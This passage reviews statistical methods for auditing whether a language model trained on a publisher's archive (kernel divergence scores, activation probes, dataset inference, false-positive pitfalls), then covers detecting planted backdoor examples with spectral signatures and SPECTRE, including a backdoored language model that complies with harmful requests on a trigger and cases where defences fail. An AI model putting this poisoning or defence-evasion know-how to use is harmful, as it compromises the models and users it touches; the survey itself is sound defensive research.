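| Perplexity | 0.933 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Perplexity adjusted for how well the text compresses | 0.968 | −1.000 | 0.997 |

The Kernel Divergence Score's 0.990 is its average correlation with the share of seen records, not the fraction of records it classifies correctly. A score averaged over hundreds of records will track that share closely even if it is a poor guide to whether any one record was seen. For example, if seen and unseen records differ by half a standard deviation on some measure, the AUC for single records is only 0.64, but the average over 700 records has a correlation of about 0.97 with the seen share. The −1.000 in the last row shows that a consistent difference can also be in the wrong direction.

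In all three benchmarks, the seen and unseen records also differ in date, so the score may partly reflect when people wrote the text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also tested six parts of the Pile, a public training corpus, treating its training split as seen and its validation split as unseen. All six correlations were positive, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. They ranged from 0.891 to 1.000 and averaged 0.944.

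Choi and colleagues do not say which model they used for the Pile test. If it was the Mistral model from their main experiments, the labels are assumptions, because Mistral has not published its training data. The test would be stronger on Pythia, which did train on the Pile, with a model known not to have trained on it as a control.

On WikiMIA, the correlation fell from 0.999 to 0.683 when Choi and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and used the average similarity in the original matrix. An auditor who only records activations is in a similar position, and even the 0.683 may be partly due to dates. Replacing the distance-based similarity with inner products lowered the correlation only from 0.999 to 0.998. The inner-product version uses the matrix most closely related to the covariance spectrum, but it compares the two matrices entry by entry, so the result depends on which records moved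 and not on the eigenvalues alone.

### Ranking datasets

The score is meant to rank datasets for one model. It doesn't estimate the probability that the developer used a dataset, and Choi and colleagues warn against comparing scores between models. An auditor with a matched control model should therefore calculate the difference between the archive's score and the held-out set's score within each model, then compare the two differences.

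Dataset size can also distort the score. Choi and colleagues ranked 11 popular benchmarks for 13 language models. On average, MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, appeared the most contaminated, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 10,042 records, the least. The rank correlation between a benchmark's size and its average position is 0.98. The formula alone would produce this pattern. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records, while E grows roughly in proportion to the number of records, so a larger dataset gets a more negative score for the same typical change. One pass through a larger dataset also takes more fine-tuning steps. The experiments with mixtures avoided this problem because all mixtures from the same benchmark were the same size.

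Scores vary even between samples of equal size. When Choi and colleagues drew five samples with the same share of seen records, the scores differed from their mean by an average of 14% on WikiMIA and 25% on ArxivTection. The publisher's auditor would need to score many random samples of held-out articles to learn how large a difference arises by chance.

### G-Drift

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, also disturb the model, but one record at a time and in the opposite direction. Their method takes a single gradient step that makes the correct answer to a question less likely. Before and after the step, it records the loss, the answer's raw score and the activations' position along a random direction. It also records how far the activations moved. A classifier trained on labelled examples uses these seven numbers to predict whether the record was in the training data.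 It reached AUCs of 0.90 to nearly 1.00 on three language models.

The controls are too weak for this to count as evidence about training data. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the member questions to make them memorise the answers strongly. The non-members were questions about events after the model's original training, or questions with plausible but wrong answers. Even a model trained on neither group would tend to assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones, and to old facts than to new ones. Ranjan and colleagues don't report the method's AUC on the models before fine-tuning, or the AUC of a classifier given only the text. In the test they analysed, activations moved only slightly further for members than for non-members, with averages of 0.722 and 0.703 on a scale from 0 to 1.

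A fairer version would fine-tune on a random half of a set of true questions and use the other half as non-members.

### What a probe finds after controlling for the text

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. An auditor could train one to separate the archive from the held-out set, but the probe would use any difference between them, including dates and writing style. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tries to measure how much better a probe does than the text alone would allow.

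Braun first subtracted the accuracy of a classifier that used only nuisance features. These were the average token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), short sequences of characters, surface properties such as length and punctuation, and the text's likelihood under an unrelated language model. In simulations without any memorisation, taking the largest excess accuracy across all layers gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 nuisance features and 99% of the time with 1,200.

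The final method therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. A difference in wording should already be visible in the embeddings, while recognition of a familiar text should emerge in later layers. The method multiplies each layer's accuracy by a weight and adds the results, using weights that sum to zero. With weights of −1, 0 and 1 for an early, a middle and a late layer, accuracies of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.56 give a weighted sum of 0.04. Subtracting the same nuisance accuracy from all three layers doesn't change this sum, so the number of nuisance features no longer affects it.

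Accuracy can also change with depth for reasons unrelated to memorisation. To correct for this, Braun takes part of the reference set, none of which the model should have trained on, and splits it into two groups that differ in a surface feature. Braun tries to make these groups as easy to tell apart at the embedding layer as the disputed and reference sets are. Braun then subtracts their accuracy profile, as a placebo, from the profile for the disputed and reference sets, and shuffles the labels many times to see how large a result chance would produce.

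Braun ran the method on two Pythia models and on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by adding a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, to its training data.

| Model and data | Accuracy from the text alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, WikiMIA | 0.86 | No verdict, because the texts differ too much |
| Pythia, two parts of the Pile | 0.49 to 0.52 | No signal (p from 0.94 to 1.00) |
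| Contaminated model, questions repeated 50 times | 0.51 to 0.52 | No signal (p = 0.31 and 0.22) |
| Contaminated model, questions repeated 7 times | 0.51 | No signal (p = 0.07 and 0.80) |

The 0.07 was originally 0.0075, which would have been a positive result. But the placebo profile is an estimate from a random split, and it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance results from shuffling. Once Braun included that variation, the result was no longer significant. The original result was suspicious anyway, because it came from the questions repeated seven times and not from those repeated 50 times.

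No reliable signal remains after the corrections. The result on the contaminated model is the most informative, because the random assignment of questions rules out systematic differences in date, source or style. The activations could still hold a trace that the method missed. In simulations, it needed a rise of one to two percentage points in accuracy between the embeddings and the best layer to detect memorisation 80% of the time, and a linear probe cannot find every kind of pattern. Braun also cites an earlier activation probe by Liu and colleagues, which was tested on similar contaminated models and reached AUCs of only 0.54 for questions that appeared once and 0.52 for those that appeared twice.

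A classifier that did not use the model could separate WikiMIA's two groups with 86% accuracy but did no better than chance on the Wikipedia part of the Pile. Choi and colleagues' Kernel Divergence Score result of 0.891 on that part of the Pile is therefore harder to attribute to differences in the text than their 0.999 on WikiMIA, provided the model had trained on one split and not the other.

### Information that the outputs don't reveal

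Activations would be especially useful to an auditor if they held evidence of training that the model's outputs concealed. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measure the two separately, layer by layer. They give the model a text and compare three predictions of each next token:

- The baseline knows only how common each token is.
- A linear probe, trained for the purpose, predicts the token from the layer's activations. Its improvement over the baseline is the decodable information, D.
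- The model's own output layer, applied directly to the same activations, makes another prediction. Its improvement over the baseline is the used information, U.

Suppose the baseline gives the correct token a probability of 1%, the probe gives it 20% and the output layer gives it 5%. The losses, which are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, are 4.6, 1.6 and 3.0. D is then 3.0, U is 1.6, and the gap of 1.4 is information that the activations contain but the output layer doesn't yet use.

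D and U describe how predictable the next token is, so neither shows membership directly. Dai and colleagues compare how much each changes during training for members and non-members. If D rises by 0.10 for members and 0.06 for non-members, the membership effect is 0.04. Subtracting the non-members' change removes any effect that training has on all such texts.

After the language model Qwen2-7B was fine-tuned on mathematics problems with worked solutions, the membership effect in the deeper layers was 0.042 for D and 0.182 for U. Training therefore narrowed the gap between D and U by 0.14 for members relative to non-members. Most of the evidence was in information the output layer could already use, so in this case an auditor would have gained little by looking beyond the outputs. A test on another model gave a consistent result. After fine-tuning, a membership probe did no better than before,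 with AUCs of 0.30 to 0.55 across layers, while a simple loss-based attack reached 0.61. These tests used only 32 to 64 problems in each group, so they could have missed a small effect.

Dai and colleagues also looked at a leading direction. They used an attack that trains the disputed model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for reconstructing the candidate text. One direction accounted for 78% to 95% of the variance in how the activations shifted, compared with 2% to 3.5% for random directions. This direction would produce a very large spike in a spectrum, but members and non-members largely shared it, so an auditor would have been wrong to treat the spike's size as evidence of membership.

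### Data used in reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, usually by rewarding correct final answers. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B this way on 640 mathematics problems, including 64 members from the MATH-500 benchmark, and held out 64 similar problems as non-members. The membership effect in the deeper layers was only 0.002 for D and 0.028 for U. A loss-based attack performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.494, compared with 0.908 after two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on the worked solutions.

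The training raised the model's accuracy on the members from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on the non-members fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. Dai and colleagues attribute the missing signal to the reward, which depended only on the final answer and not on the text of the worked solution. A developer could therefore have used a dataset in reinforcement learning even if neither the loss nor these measures reveal it.

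*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) reports a more positive result for models trained by reinforcement learning. The method removes key information from a question and compares the size and direction of the resulting shift in activations with the shifts caused by rewording the original question. It also measures how much the activations vary across rewordings of the incomplete question. On one published model, the combined score had an AUC of 0.80 and identified 46% of members at a false positive rate of 5%.

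Comparing each question with its own rewordings should remove some of the effect of its subject. But Gwak and colleagues used only 30 members from the model's training set and 30 non-members from a 2026 mathematics competition, so the groups differ in source and date, and perhaps in difficulty. With 30 non-members, a false positive rate of 5% allows only one false positive, so a single unusual problem could change the 46% considerably. Randomly splitting one pool of problems into members and non-members before training, as was done for the contaminated model that Braun tested, would show how much of the 0.80 comes from training.

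## Testing a whole dataset at once

Hardly any of the measurements so far could show whether a model had trained on one particular record. Dataset inference pools many records instead. Chance differences between records tend to cancel in an average, but a small effect that training has on all of them remains. Any other consistent difference between the archive and the held-out set also remains, so the result depends heavily on how the auditor chose the two sets.

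### From stolen models to language models

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced the method to help a company prove that someone had stolen its image classifier or the private data used to train it. Training tends to move the boundaries between a classifier's labels away from the training images. The researchers therefore estimated each image's distance from the nearest boundary and compared the company's private training images with public ones. Fifty private images were enough to identify stolen models with more than 99% confidence.

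They used a simple linear classifier to explain why averaging helps. Each record has a few informative features and D features of pure noise. Training on a record adds a copy of its noise to the weights, which later makes the classifier slightly more confident about that record. With m training records, the gain in confidence is √(D/m) standard deviations. For 900 noise features and 50,000 records, the gain is only 0.13 standard deviations, so a guess about whether a single record was used in training would be right 52.6% of the time. But the average confidence over all 50,000 training records would differ from the average over 50,000 new ones by about 21 standard errors.

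An owner who reveals only a few records loses most of this advantage. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, derived a formula for the false positive rate. For the same example, it gives 37% if the owner reveals 50 records. In their tests on real classifiers, the version that needs only a model's outputs wrongly flagged models as stolen, with high confidence, when they had been trained independently on other images from the same source. A thief could also escape detection by training on deliberately perturbed images, though this lowered the model's accuracy by about 6 to 13 percentage points.

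In 2024, Maini and colleagues adapted the method to language models. Their version has four steps:

1. Divide both the disputed dataset and the held-out set into two halves, A and B.
2. Give every record 52 scores from existing membership tests. These include the model's loss, the probability of the least likely tokens, and the change in loss after adding typos or synonyms.
3. On the A halves, use linear regression to learn the weights that best separate disputed records from held-out ones.
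4. On the B halves, combine each record's scores using those weights, and compare the two averages with a t-test. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution.

The regression is needed because no single score worked on every kind of text. It has to be fitted and tested on separate halves of the data because a regression on 52 scores will always separate two groups to some extent by chance. If all 52 scores were pure noise, fitting them to 1,000 records in each group would typically produce an apparent difference of about 0.33 standard deviations, which would look overwhelmingly significant in a t-test on the same records.

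Maini and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia models and 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 records in each group, it distinguished the training split from the validation split in every part, at a threshold of p < 0.1. For more than half the parts, about 100 records were enough. The method worked better on larger models, which memorise more.

They reported no false positives, but their check was easy to pass. They compared random halves of the validation data, which had no systematic differences, and with 500 records in each half, the test was less sensitive than in the main experiment. A stricter check would compare the training and validation splits using a model trained on neither.

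### How averaging magnifies bias

Suppose that the combined score has an AUC of 0.52 for single records. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the AUC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.52 therefore means a d of about 0.07. The number of records the auditor needs in each group is

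n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²/d²

Setting z₁ to 2.33 limits false positives to 1%, and setting z₂ to 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a dataset that was used in training. The test then needs about 5,200 records in each group, in addition to those used to learn the weights.

Suppose that the developer never used the archive, but its articles score 0.05 standard deviations closer to training data than the held-out articles do. They might be slightly older, for example, or on more familiar subjects. With 5,200 records in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/5,200), or about 0.02. A difference of 0.05 is therefore about 2.5 standard errors, which gives a typical p-value of about 0.005. The test would give a false positive 59% of the time, although its nominal rate is 1%.

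| AUC for single records | Difference in standard deviations | Records needed in each group | False positive rate with an innocent difference of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 200 | 3% |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 820 | 10% |
| 0.52 | 0.07 | 5,200 | 59% |
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 20,700 | 99.7% |

When the signal is weaker, the auditor needs more records, and a smaller difference unrelated to training can produce a false accusation. The signal weakens if the developer used only part of the archive. If the developer used half, the average difference halves and the auditor needs four times as many records.

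Learning the weights adds to the problem, because the regression can use any difference between the groups, even one in the opposite direction from what training would cause. If the archive's articles had a higher loss than the held-out ones, the regression could give the loss a negative weight, and the higher loss would then count as evidence of training.

### False positives on one author's blog

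In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), Zhao, Maini and colleagues showed how easily such false positives arise. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them for one pass. They then ran dataset inference on posts the model had not been trained on, using other such posts as the held-out set.

The test wrongly indicated every time that the model had been trained on the data. When the researchers took five passages from each post, a classifier given only the text separated the two groups with an AUC of just 52.0%, yet the test's p-value was 0.002. With 25 passages from each post, the classifier's AUC rose to 58.6% and the test's p-value was below 0.001.

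Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the posts' varied topics. Taking several passages from each post probably made the error worse. A t-test treats all passages as independent, but passages from one post share a subject and vocabulary. If differences between posts accounted for a fifth of the variance in scores, taking 25 passages from each post would make the true standard error about 2.4 times the one the t-test uses. The publisher's auditor should therefore keep all the passages from an article in the same half of the data, and count articles rather than passages when calculating the p-value.

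### Generating the held-out set

Zhao and colleagues address this problem by generating held-out text from the disputed text itself. They cut the documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune a language model on one portion. They then split each remaining passage in two and use the fine-tuned model to generate a new ending for each beginning. The real endings become the disputed set, and the generated endings become the held-out set, which the developer cannot have trained on.

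The generated text has to be very close to the original. When GPT-4 paraphrased the passages, a text classifier could tell real from generated text with an AUC of 99.0%. With the fine-tuned generator, the AUC was 52.2%. Even that small difference can mislead the test, so the researchers train two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones, one using only the text and the other also using the membership scores from the disputed model. If the second classifier does significantly better, they conclude that the model trained on the real text. They also force the weights on the membership scores to be positive, because generated text is usually easier to predict than human writing and the second classifier might otherwise use that difference to separate the groups.

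On the blog, adding the membership scores raised the AUC from 53.8% to 55.6% for posts the model had trained on (p = 0.01). For unseen posts it rose only to 53.9% (p = 0.13). At a threshold of 0.05, the method gave the right answer for both the training split and the unused split of 16 parts of the Pile. However, four of the 16 unused splits had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 used for the 2024 method.

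The remedy depends on the text classifier detecting every relevant difference between real and generated text. If it misses one that affects the model's loss, the second classifier will outperform it even if the developer never used the data.

A related method for image generators estimates how much of a dataset the developer used. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) create a reference set by redrawing the disputed images with another kind of generator. They also pass the originals through part of that generator, so that both sets have the same artefacts. They treat the disputed images' scores as a mixture of two distributions, one for used images and one for unused images, and estimate the proportions. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the estimated share was off by 0.058 on average. But they did not test the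 method on completely unused datasets, so we don't know how large a share it would report for one.

### The Reliability Gap

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested these methods under more realistic conditions. They used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Pythia, OLMo 2, medical models and Polish-language models. The datasets were parts of the Pile, the Polish models' fine-tuning data, and benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and medicine. They knew or assumed from the developers' documentation which splits each model had trained on.

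They compared Maini and colleagues' method, Zhao and colleagues' version of it that uses generated text, and CoDeC. CoDeC measures how often a model becomes less confident about a record after seeing another record from the same dataset. The extra record should help the model with an unfamiliar dataset, but add little for a familiar one, where it may disrupt recall. Of the 335 tests, 201 (60%) gave the correct result. Their detailed results follow.

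| Method | Used datasets detected | Unused datasets wrongly flagged | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with real held-out data | 23 of 48 | 14 of 96 | 105 of 144 |
| Dataset inference with generated held-out data | 1 of 19 | 4 of 28 | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 25 of 48 | 34 of 96 | 71 of 144 |

The remaining CoDeC results were inconclusive or wrong. Because 220 of the 335 tests involved unused data, always answering "not used" would have been right more often than the three methods together.

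Dataset inference did best on the Pile, where the splits are nearly random. It detected the training split in 12 of 16 tests, with no false positives. It did give false positives when the researchers used a benchmark's test split as the held-out set for its training split. OLMo 2 had not been trained on either split of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or DROP, a reading test, but the method flagged both benchmarks' training splits as training data at all three model sizes. The p-values for MMLU rounded to 0.00. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction.

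All 14 of the method's false positives came from the 24 tests on training splits that the model had not trained on, so it was wrong in more than half of those tests. These tests are also the closest match to the publisher's dispute, in which the archive and the held-out articles come from the same source but were separated by an editor or a publication schedule rather than at random.

The version with generated text failed on the Pile for a different reason. The researchers gave it only 2,000 documents from each part, about the size of a benchmark, and the generator could not learn to imitate them. The text classifier separated real from generated endings with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, so membership scores could add little. The method detected none of the 16 training splits and wrongly flagged one part's validation split at all four model sizes, so only 12 of its 32 results were correct.

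Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the test with text released by Zhao and colleagues, whose generators had been trained on nearly all of each part. The classifier's AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct results rose to 23. There were no false accusations, but the method still missed nine of the 16 training splits. It missed Common Crawl and Stack Exchange at every model size, although Zhao and colleagues had detected both. The audit used default settings and only a few membership scores, so better tuning might improve the results. A publisher with a few thousand articles would probably be closer to the small-scale case.

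CoDeC flagged both the training split and the unused split of every part of the Pile. On EuroParl, a collection of parliamentary proceedings, the unused split scored slightly higher than the training split. CoDeC's score may therefore help support a claim about the kind of data a model was trained on, but it doesn't show which articles from a source the developer used.

### When the model returns only text

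When a service withholds token probabilities, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (*Hey, That's My Data!*, 2025) use its fine-tuning interface instead. They fine-tune the model on part of the disputed dataset and have it complete other passages from that dataset before and after fine-tuning. They do the same with a held-out set and test whether the completions changed by different amounts for the two datasets.

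On the smallest Pythia model tested, the method detected 15 of 22 training splits from the Pile at p < 0.1, with no false positives. Its AUC for distinguishing whole training splits from validation splits was 0.979, compared with 0.789 for the 2024 method. But there were only 22 validation splits, so a single false positive would have made the false positive rate nearly 5%.

Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, at an estimated cost of $156 per dataset. The p-value was 0.00006 for books thought to be in its training data and 0.71 for other books. This evidence is weaker because the two groups of books in that benchmark differ in date. A developer could try to hide the signal by adding random noise to a model's outputs, but in one model this pushed the p-value above 0.1 only when it also more than doubled the model's perplexity.

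The explanation for the signal is less certain. Xiong and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes a model's outputs more on data it has already seen, while Choi and colleagues' Kernel Divergence Score is based on the assumption that activations change less on such data. Both could be true, since the first method compares text after about nine passes through the data and the second compares activations after one. But Xiong and colleagues' statistical test detects a difference in either direction, so a positive result doesn't confirm their explanation, and their method depends on a well-matched held-out set as much as the others do.

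An auditor with enough computing power could train reference models with and without the disputed data, as in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025). That method was right every time when the innocent models, those not trained on the disputed data, had trained on data from other sources. The test is harder when innocent models have trained on different data from the same source, and there an earlier method in the same comparison had a false positive rate close to 30% on two datasets.

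### Where a spectrum could enter

Dataset inference can use any score that varies between records, so a spectral measurement could be added as a fifty-third score. When the auditor runs an article through the model, each layer produces a table of activations with one row per token, and the effective rank of that table can serve as a score for the article. The article's gradient in each layer is also a matrix, so its singular values could provide a score too. The auditor would have to cut all articles to the same length, because the rank of either matrix cannot exceed the number of tokens. The weight-matrix stable rank that Preen and Smith studied would not work, because it would be the same for every record.

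No published version of dataset inference appears to use such a score. The closest record-level tests are *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), which uses the size, location and concentration of a text's gradients, and *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025), which uses the neurons a text activates. A 2022 version of dataset inference for models that learn without labels compared the distributions of their internal representations by fitting a mixture of Gaussians. Each Gaussian has a covariance matrix, so spectral differences could have contributed to the result, but the test did not isolate their effect.

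A spectral score would help only if it added information to the existing 52 scores. In the earlier example, an independent score with a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would raise the combined difference from 0.07 to about 0.087 and cut the number of records needed from 5,200 to about 3,500. Braun tested activation probes on similar data and found no reliable signal, so even a difference of 0.05 may be optimistic.

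The auditor could also compare the spectra of the two whole sets. They would compute the difference in effective rank between the archive and the held-out articles, then shuffle the articles between the sets 999 times, recomputing the difference each time. If the real difference were larger than all the shuffled ones, the p-value would be 0.001. This avoids the assumptions of a t-test, but a difference between the sets that is unrelated to training would still produce a false positive.

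An attacker testing whether a model was trained on a given record may need far fewer reference records from the same population if the population's covariance matrix is already known. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) showed this in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* for a very simple model, the average of n training records plus random noise of relative size ρ. The attacker needs roughly the smaller of n and 1/ρ² reference records if the covariance matrix is known, and at least about n + n²ρ² if it isn't. With 10,000 training records and ρ = 0.1, the requirement rises from about a hundred reference records to about a million, ignoring constant factors. A neural network is much more complicated, but a held-out set that is large enough to set a threshold may still be far too small to estimate a useful covariance spectrum.

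### What the auditor needs before running the test

The auditor should first use a similar model with known training data to estimate how strong the signal is likely to be, then work out how many records are needed to detect it. Correcting for differences not caused by training requires additional records. In one of Braun's simulations, estimating this correction from half as many records as the main comparison raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.

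The held-out set must also be absent from the training data. An article that the publisher has accepted but not released may already be online as a preprint, and the developer may have collected it there. Maini and colleagues suggest using an author's unpublished drafts, which are more likely to be private. But a rejected draft may be less polished than the published version, and the test could detect that difference instead of whether the model was trained on the published text.

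Finally, the auditor needs evidence that the two sets are exchangeable. This means that if the developer had used neither, nobody could do better than chance at telling which set an article came from. Braun lists three ways to get close to this:

- Someone assigns records to the two sets at random before training. Only this guarantees exchangeability.
- Someone writes a new set to match the old one. The writers of GSM1k, for example, matched an existing set of school mathematics problems on difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers.
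- The auditor uses a corpus that already has a held-out split from the same source, such as the Pile.

A publisher could use random assignment for future articles by drawing lots to decide which finished ones to release first. For an existing archive, it would have to rely on matching.

A text classifier that performs at chance is useful but insufficient evidence that the two sets match. With 1,000 records in each group, the margin of error on its AUC is about 0.025, so a chance-level result could not rule out the 52.0% that made the test give a wrong result on the blog posts. The auditor should also run the complete test on models that cannot have trained on the archive. If those models produce small p-values too, the two sets differ for some other reason. Even if ten independent models produced no false positives, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence,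 so claiming a rate of 1% would require several hundred models.

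## Finding planted examples in a training set

The best-known success of spectral detection comes from computer security. An attacker who can add examples to a training set can give the model a backdoor. For example, the attacker might add pictures of trucks that are labelled "deer" and have one coloured pixel in a fixed place. The trained model still recognises ordinary trucks, but it classifies any truck with that pixel as a deer. A developer who suspects a backdoor wants to find and delete the planted examples.

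Unlike the publisher, the developer has the whole training set and knows that the model trained on every row. The developer wants to find the rows an attacker planted, while the publisher, which has only its own archive, wants to find out whether the model trained on it at all.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that planted images tend to create a leading direction of their own in a network's activations. Their method has seven steps:

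1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. Take all the training images with one label and record each image's activations in a late layer.
3. Subtract the average of these activations from each image's activations.
4. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector, the direction in which the images vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction.
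6. Remove the images with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as the largest number of planted images thought likely.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch on what is left.

If the top direction is (1, 0), an image with centred activations (6, 1) scores 36 and one with (1, 6) scores 1, although both vectors have the same length. Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of planted and clean images overlapped a lot.

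They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In each of 18 runs, they added 250 planted images to one label. Before the removal step, the networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and nearly 100% of new images that contained the trigger. The method removed about 97% of the planted images overall, leaving none in half of the runs and 57 in the worst one. After retraining, the networks gave the attacker's label to images with the trigger about as rarely as a network trained on clean data would.

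Adding planted cars to the images of cats visibly changed the spectrum, raising the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 but the second only from 892 to 1,031. The same analysis failed on the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues attribute this to training, which encourages the network to amplify the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the method as most natural when planted examples share a feature that clean examples of the same class lack.

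The algorithm always removes the highest-scoring images, even from a clean dataset. If a developer assumes up to 250 planted images and runs the algorithm on all ten labels, it removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of which were not planted. A developer with 50,000 images can easily spare that many, but a high score is not evidence that anyone planted a particular image.

### How far apart the groups must be

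Tran and colleagues also proved a lemma about when the top direction separates the two groups. Suppose planted examples make up a fraction ε of the data, with ε below one half, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, then there is a cutoff on the distance from the overall mean along the top direction such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie above it and less than a fraction ε of the planted ones lie below it. With 5,000 clean images and 250 planted ones, almost as many clean images as planted ones could still lie above the cutoff.

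The proof uses the formula behind the spike threshold. If Δ is the difference between the two means, the covariance of the combined data is the average covariance within the groups plus ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. When Δ is long enough, this last term dominates and the top eigenvector aligns more closely with Δ. Under the lemma's condition, the means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along that eigenvector. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from its mean. A cutoff about halfway between the means therefore separates nearly all the examples.

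The table compares the lemma's distance with the distance that would be enough if the data were normally distributed and the auditor already knew the right direction.

| Planted share | Distance in the lemma | Distance if the direction is known |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ | 3.3σ |
| 1% | 24σ | 4.7σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ | 6.2σ |
| One in 100,000 | 775σ | 8.5σ |

As the group's share falls, the lemma's distance grows very quickly, but the other distance barely changes. Most of the difficulty with a small group is finding its direction, because the group contributes so little to the total variance.

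The lemma gives a sufficient condition, and the method can work at shorter distances. Adding the planted cars moved the average activation by 7.3. If there were 500 of them, as the researchers' singular values imply, the means of the cars and the cats were about 81 apart. That is 5.6 times the largest standard deviation among the clean cats, short of the 8.1 times that would satisfy the lemma at this share. For planted planes among birds, the ratio was only 4.0. Yet in the runs with 500 planted images on these two labels, the method never left more than seven of them in the training set. The lemma's distances also assume an infinite sample. For a finite one, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10, which raises the distance for a 0.1% share from 77σ to 100σ.

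Even so, the method looks unpromising for an ordinary dataset. The 250 planted images were 0.5% of CIFAR-10, but the labels let the researchers examine one class at a time, and the planted images made up 5% of their class. A language model's training text has no such labels. If the publisher's archive were one part in 100,000 of that text, the lemma would require a distance of 775σ, whereas a typical activation vector in the earlier example of a layer with 1,024 units was only 32 standard deviations long.

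The archive also lacks a trigger, and there is little reason to expect the model to amplify whatever distinguishes its articles from a rival's. Tran and colleagues did show that the method can work on a fairly varied class. When they merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", it still removed every planted car. But cats and dogs are much more alike than the documents in a web-scale corpus.

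### Measuring the ordinary variation first

Later tests of the method were less favourable. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that the method removed less than half of the planted images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and less than 30% from a set of traffic signs. In *SPECTRE* (2021), Hayase, Kong and colleagues explain that it can fail even on CIFAR-10, because clean images often vary so much in some directions that the top direction is unrelated to the planted images.

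Suppose clean activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and 5% of the images are planted and shifted by 6 along the second direction. The shift raises the variance there to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or about 2.7. The top direction is still the first one, so the scores don't reflect the shift. Whitening fixes this by rescaling the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction. The variances become 1 and 2.7, and the top direction is now the one along which the planted images are shifted.

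The developer can't use the covariance of the whole dataset for this because it includes the planted images. Dividing by the full 2.7 would make both variances 1 and hide the shift. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits how much a small group of unusual points can affect the estimated mean and covariance.

The number of samples needed for this kind of estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 units but only about 5,000 images per label, so they first reduced the activations to at most about 100 leading directions. After whitening, they scored each image with a blend of its squared length and its squared projection onto the top direction. They also repeated the experiment without some of these steps, using a one-pixel trigger.

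| Planted images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |

With 250 planted images, the backdoor worked 89% of the time without any defence, 88% after Tran and colleagues' 2018 method and 0.1% after SPECTRE. With 125 planted images, the 2018 method raised the backdoor's success rate from 63% to 83%, because it removed clean images and left the planted ones.

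SPECTRE still relies on an assumed number of planted images. It correctly identified the label the attacker targeted in every test where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time. But it always chooses the label with the highest average score, so it would also choose one in a clean dataset.

### Planted text and code

Researchers have since tried spectral methods on language and code models. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a language model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. The top two directions of the activations separated the two groups when they mixed 313 prompts containing the trigger with 626 others, but not when they included only ten triggered prompts. The leading directions of ΔW worked much better, flagging 93% to 100% of triggered prompts across several models.

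Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried 28 settings of the 2018 method against nine attacks on code models. Other settings beat the usual ones in six attacks, but no single setting was best in all nine. In one attack, where 5% of the examples were planted, the backdoor still worked every time after the defence was run with the usual settings, but only 4% of the time with better ones. The researchers could compare settings because they knew the trigger and could measure how often it worked. A developer would not know the trigger or how many examples to remove.

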